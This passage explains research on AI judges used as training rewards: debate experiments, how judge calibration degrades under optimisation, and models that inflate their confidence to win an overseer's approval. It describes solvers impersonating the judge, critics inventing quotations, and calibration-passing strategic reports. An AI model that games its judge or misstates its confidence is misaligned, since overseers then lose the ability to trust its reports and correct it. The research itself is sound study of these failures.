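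In the basic version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earned 0.75. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge voted. If the solver earned 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. The same model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. A third version rewarded the solver for matching the true answer.

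| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the two other peaks, and its accuracy stayed near its highest level as training continued. That stability probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer needs the true answers to find the peak and wouldn't need the judge if they had them.

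Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily when their judge worked alone but stayed stable for much longer when it had a critic. A change in the share of correct answers among those being judged can't explain much of the fall. Judge R from the earlier examples would score 0.60 with half the answers correct and 0.55 with 73% correct.

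The solver learned to win votes by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge's weights had not changed.

In debate, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not impersonate the judge or the critic. This suggests that the critic made a difference, but slower training could also have delayed the exploitation, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three judge-only runs differed only in their random seeds, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

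### The critic also learned to sway the judge

The critic often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward came only from votes against the solver.

When its criticism had no length limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these early experiments. The main runs therefore limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, it sometimes used capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic error.

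Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a misleading critic is acceptable if it leads to a better solver, since the developer discards the critic after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of guilt. But they acknowledge that a word limit could prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error, which would leave the solver's error uncorrected.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to that of the debates with the stronger judge. The weak judge's verdicts were less accurate from the start, but with the solver's reply they got worse at about the same rate as the stronger judge's. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline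 may matter more than the starting level. This is a problem for anyone who chooses a judge by testing it once before training.

Asking the judge to compare two solutions, a common format for judges, did not help either. The solver learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it had learned to exploit verdicts on single solutions.

Another proposed defence is to use several different judges, since they may not share weaknesses. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven and found no significant gain in accuracy for model judges, even as the panels grew. However, they did not test the most important case, in which debaters are trained against the panel.

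### Why calibration measured before training may not last

A judge's calibration depends on the cases it sees, and training changes those cases. Suppose 1% of a model's answers state that a checker has already confirmed the result. The judge gives these answers a 0.95 probability of being correct, although only 30% are, and it is perfectly calibrated on all the others. The flaw adds at most 0.0065 to the judge's ECE, and a test set of 500 answers would contain only about five of these answers.

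Now suppose the judge's probability is used as a training reward. If 0.95 is higher than the model's usual reward, training makes answers with this claim more common. Once they make up 90% of all answers, the judge's probabilities are too high by 0.585 on average. The judge still scores each kind of answer as before, but the model now mostly produces the kind that the judge overrates.

This is worse than an ordinary change of task, such as those in Afrin and Shihab's audit, because training pushes the system towards exploiting the judge's errors. This can happen even if the judge was carefully calibrated beforehand, like the one Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. Their experiments with one judge model can't establish that,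 but in every setup they tried, a solver trained only on the judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge.

The DeepMind study did not measure calibration directly, but its reward allows a rough check. Apart from penalties for bad formatting, the reward is the judge's share of favourable votes, which serves as a probability that the answer is correct. ECE is at least the gap between the average probability and the share of answers that are correct, so if the average vote share were 0.95 and 70% of answers were correct, ECE would be at least 0.25. Once the average reward is above accuracy, this minimum grows if the reward rises while accuracy falls.

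Testing on new problems doesn't rule out that a model has learned to trick the judge, because the same tricks may work on those problems too. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. This gap grew less for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. They conclude that learning to persuade a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does.

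Recalibrating the judge during training would not remove the incentive either, because a strictly increasing map still gives the highest reward to the solution with the most votes. New labels for the current model's answers would at least reveal the problem and could help a developer decide when to stop training. Without labels, a sudden change in the judge's behaviour, such as much shorter assessments, may be the only warning.

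### When the reporter gains from approval

DeepMind's judge had no stake in its verdicts. A proper scoring rule can fail when whoever reports the probability also benefits from the decision. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study a model that reports how likely its own action is to succeed and may act only if an overseer approves. If its true belief is p and it reports r, its expected payoff is, apart from a constant,

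−w(r − p)² + v × (chance of approval given r),

where w is the weight on the Brier score and v is the value of approval. Without the second term, the best report is p. If the overseer approves reports of at least t, a model with a lower belief can either report honestly and lose approval, or report t and pay a penalty of w(t − p)². It does better by exaggerating whenever

v > w(t − p)².

With w = 1 and v = 0.09, it will exaggerate by up to 0.3. An overseer who sets the threshold at 0.4, intending to approve only actions with at least that chance of success, will therefore approve every action with at least a 0.1 chance.

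Approval that rises gradually with the report also distorts the report, by roughly v/(2w) times the slope of the approval curve when v is small. The only approval rule that never rewards misreporting is one that ignores the report. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) credit the basic conflict to earlier work by Boutilier and others. They add that any rule that approves exactly the right cases gives some models a reason to exaggerate, so the overseer can't design a rule that avoids the conflict.

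The overseer can compensate for the exaggeration, though, by raising the threshold. In the same example, Lovén and Tarkoma raise it to 0.7. A model now benefits from reaching the threshold only if its belief is at least 0.4, so the overseer approves the right actions. The reports are still miscalibrated, because models with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7. If beliefs in that range are evenly spread, only about 55% of those actions succeed.

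This does no harm if the report is used only for that one decision, but it does if a person relies on the number or another system combines it with other probabilities. The correction also requires the overseer to know how much weight the model gives approval relative to accuracy. If v is really 0.16, the model will exaggerate by up to 0.4, and a threshold of 0.7 will let through actions with as little as a 0.3 chance of success.

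A judge has no incentive to exaggerate if it assesses another model's answer and its only reward is a proper score. Lovén and colleagues recommend separating the judge from the acting model in this way. Their proof assumes that the judge can estimate the chance of success as accurately as the acting model can. A weaker judge would still have an incentive to report its true estimate, but that estimate would be less accurate.

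A judge can acquire a stake in less obvious ways. It may judge its own answers and earn a reward when they pass. Damani and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because its extra point depends on whether the answer is correct, not on the stated confidence. A judge may also earn a bonus for saving reviewers' time. In the earlier example with human review, a review was worthwhile for probabilities between 0.25 and about 0.97. Suppose the judge's reward is minus its Brier score, plus 0.03 for every case it settles without a review. A judge that believes an answer has a 0.8 chance of being correct now does better by reporting just over 0.97, because the exaggeration raises its expected Brier score by slightly less than 0.03. The system then accepts the answer at an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 0.25 for a review.

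Lovén and colleagues tested the effect by having Qwen-2.5-7B answer 100 questions up to 32 times each. For each question, they selected the answer with the best combination of Brier score and a bonus for confidence above a threshold. With 32 answers to choose from, the largest bonus raised the average Brier score by 41%, from about 0.27 with no bonus to about 0.39. They did not train the model, and they used the correct answers to make the selection. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of reward favours inflated confidence, but not how quickly a model would learn to inflate it.

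Detecting inflated confidence takes many labelled cases. Lovén and colleagues derive a bound under which about 600 are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with a 5% risk of error in either direction, and the number quadruples when the exaggeration is halved.

Some strategic reports would pass a calibration check no matter how many samples it used. Suppose half of a model's tasks are easy and half are hard, it succeeds on 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, and the overseer approves any task with a reported chance of success above 0.75. If the model reports 0.8 for every task, its ECE is zero, because it succeeds on 80% of tasks overall. The overseer then approves every task, including the hard ones it should have stopped because their success rate is below the threshold.
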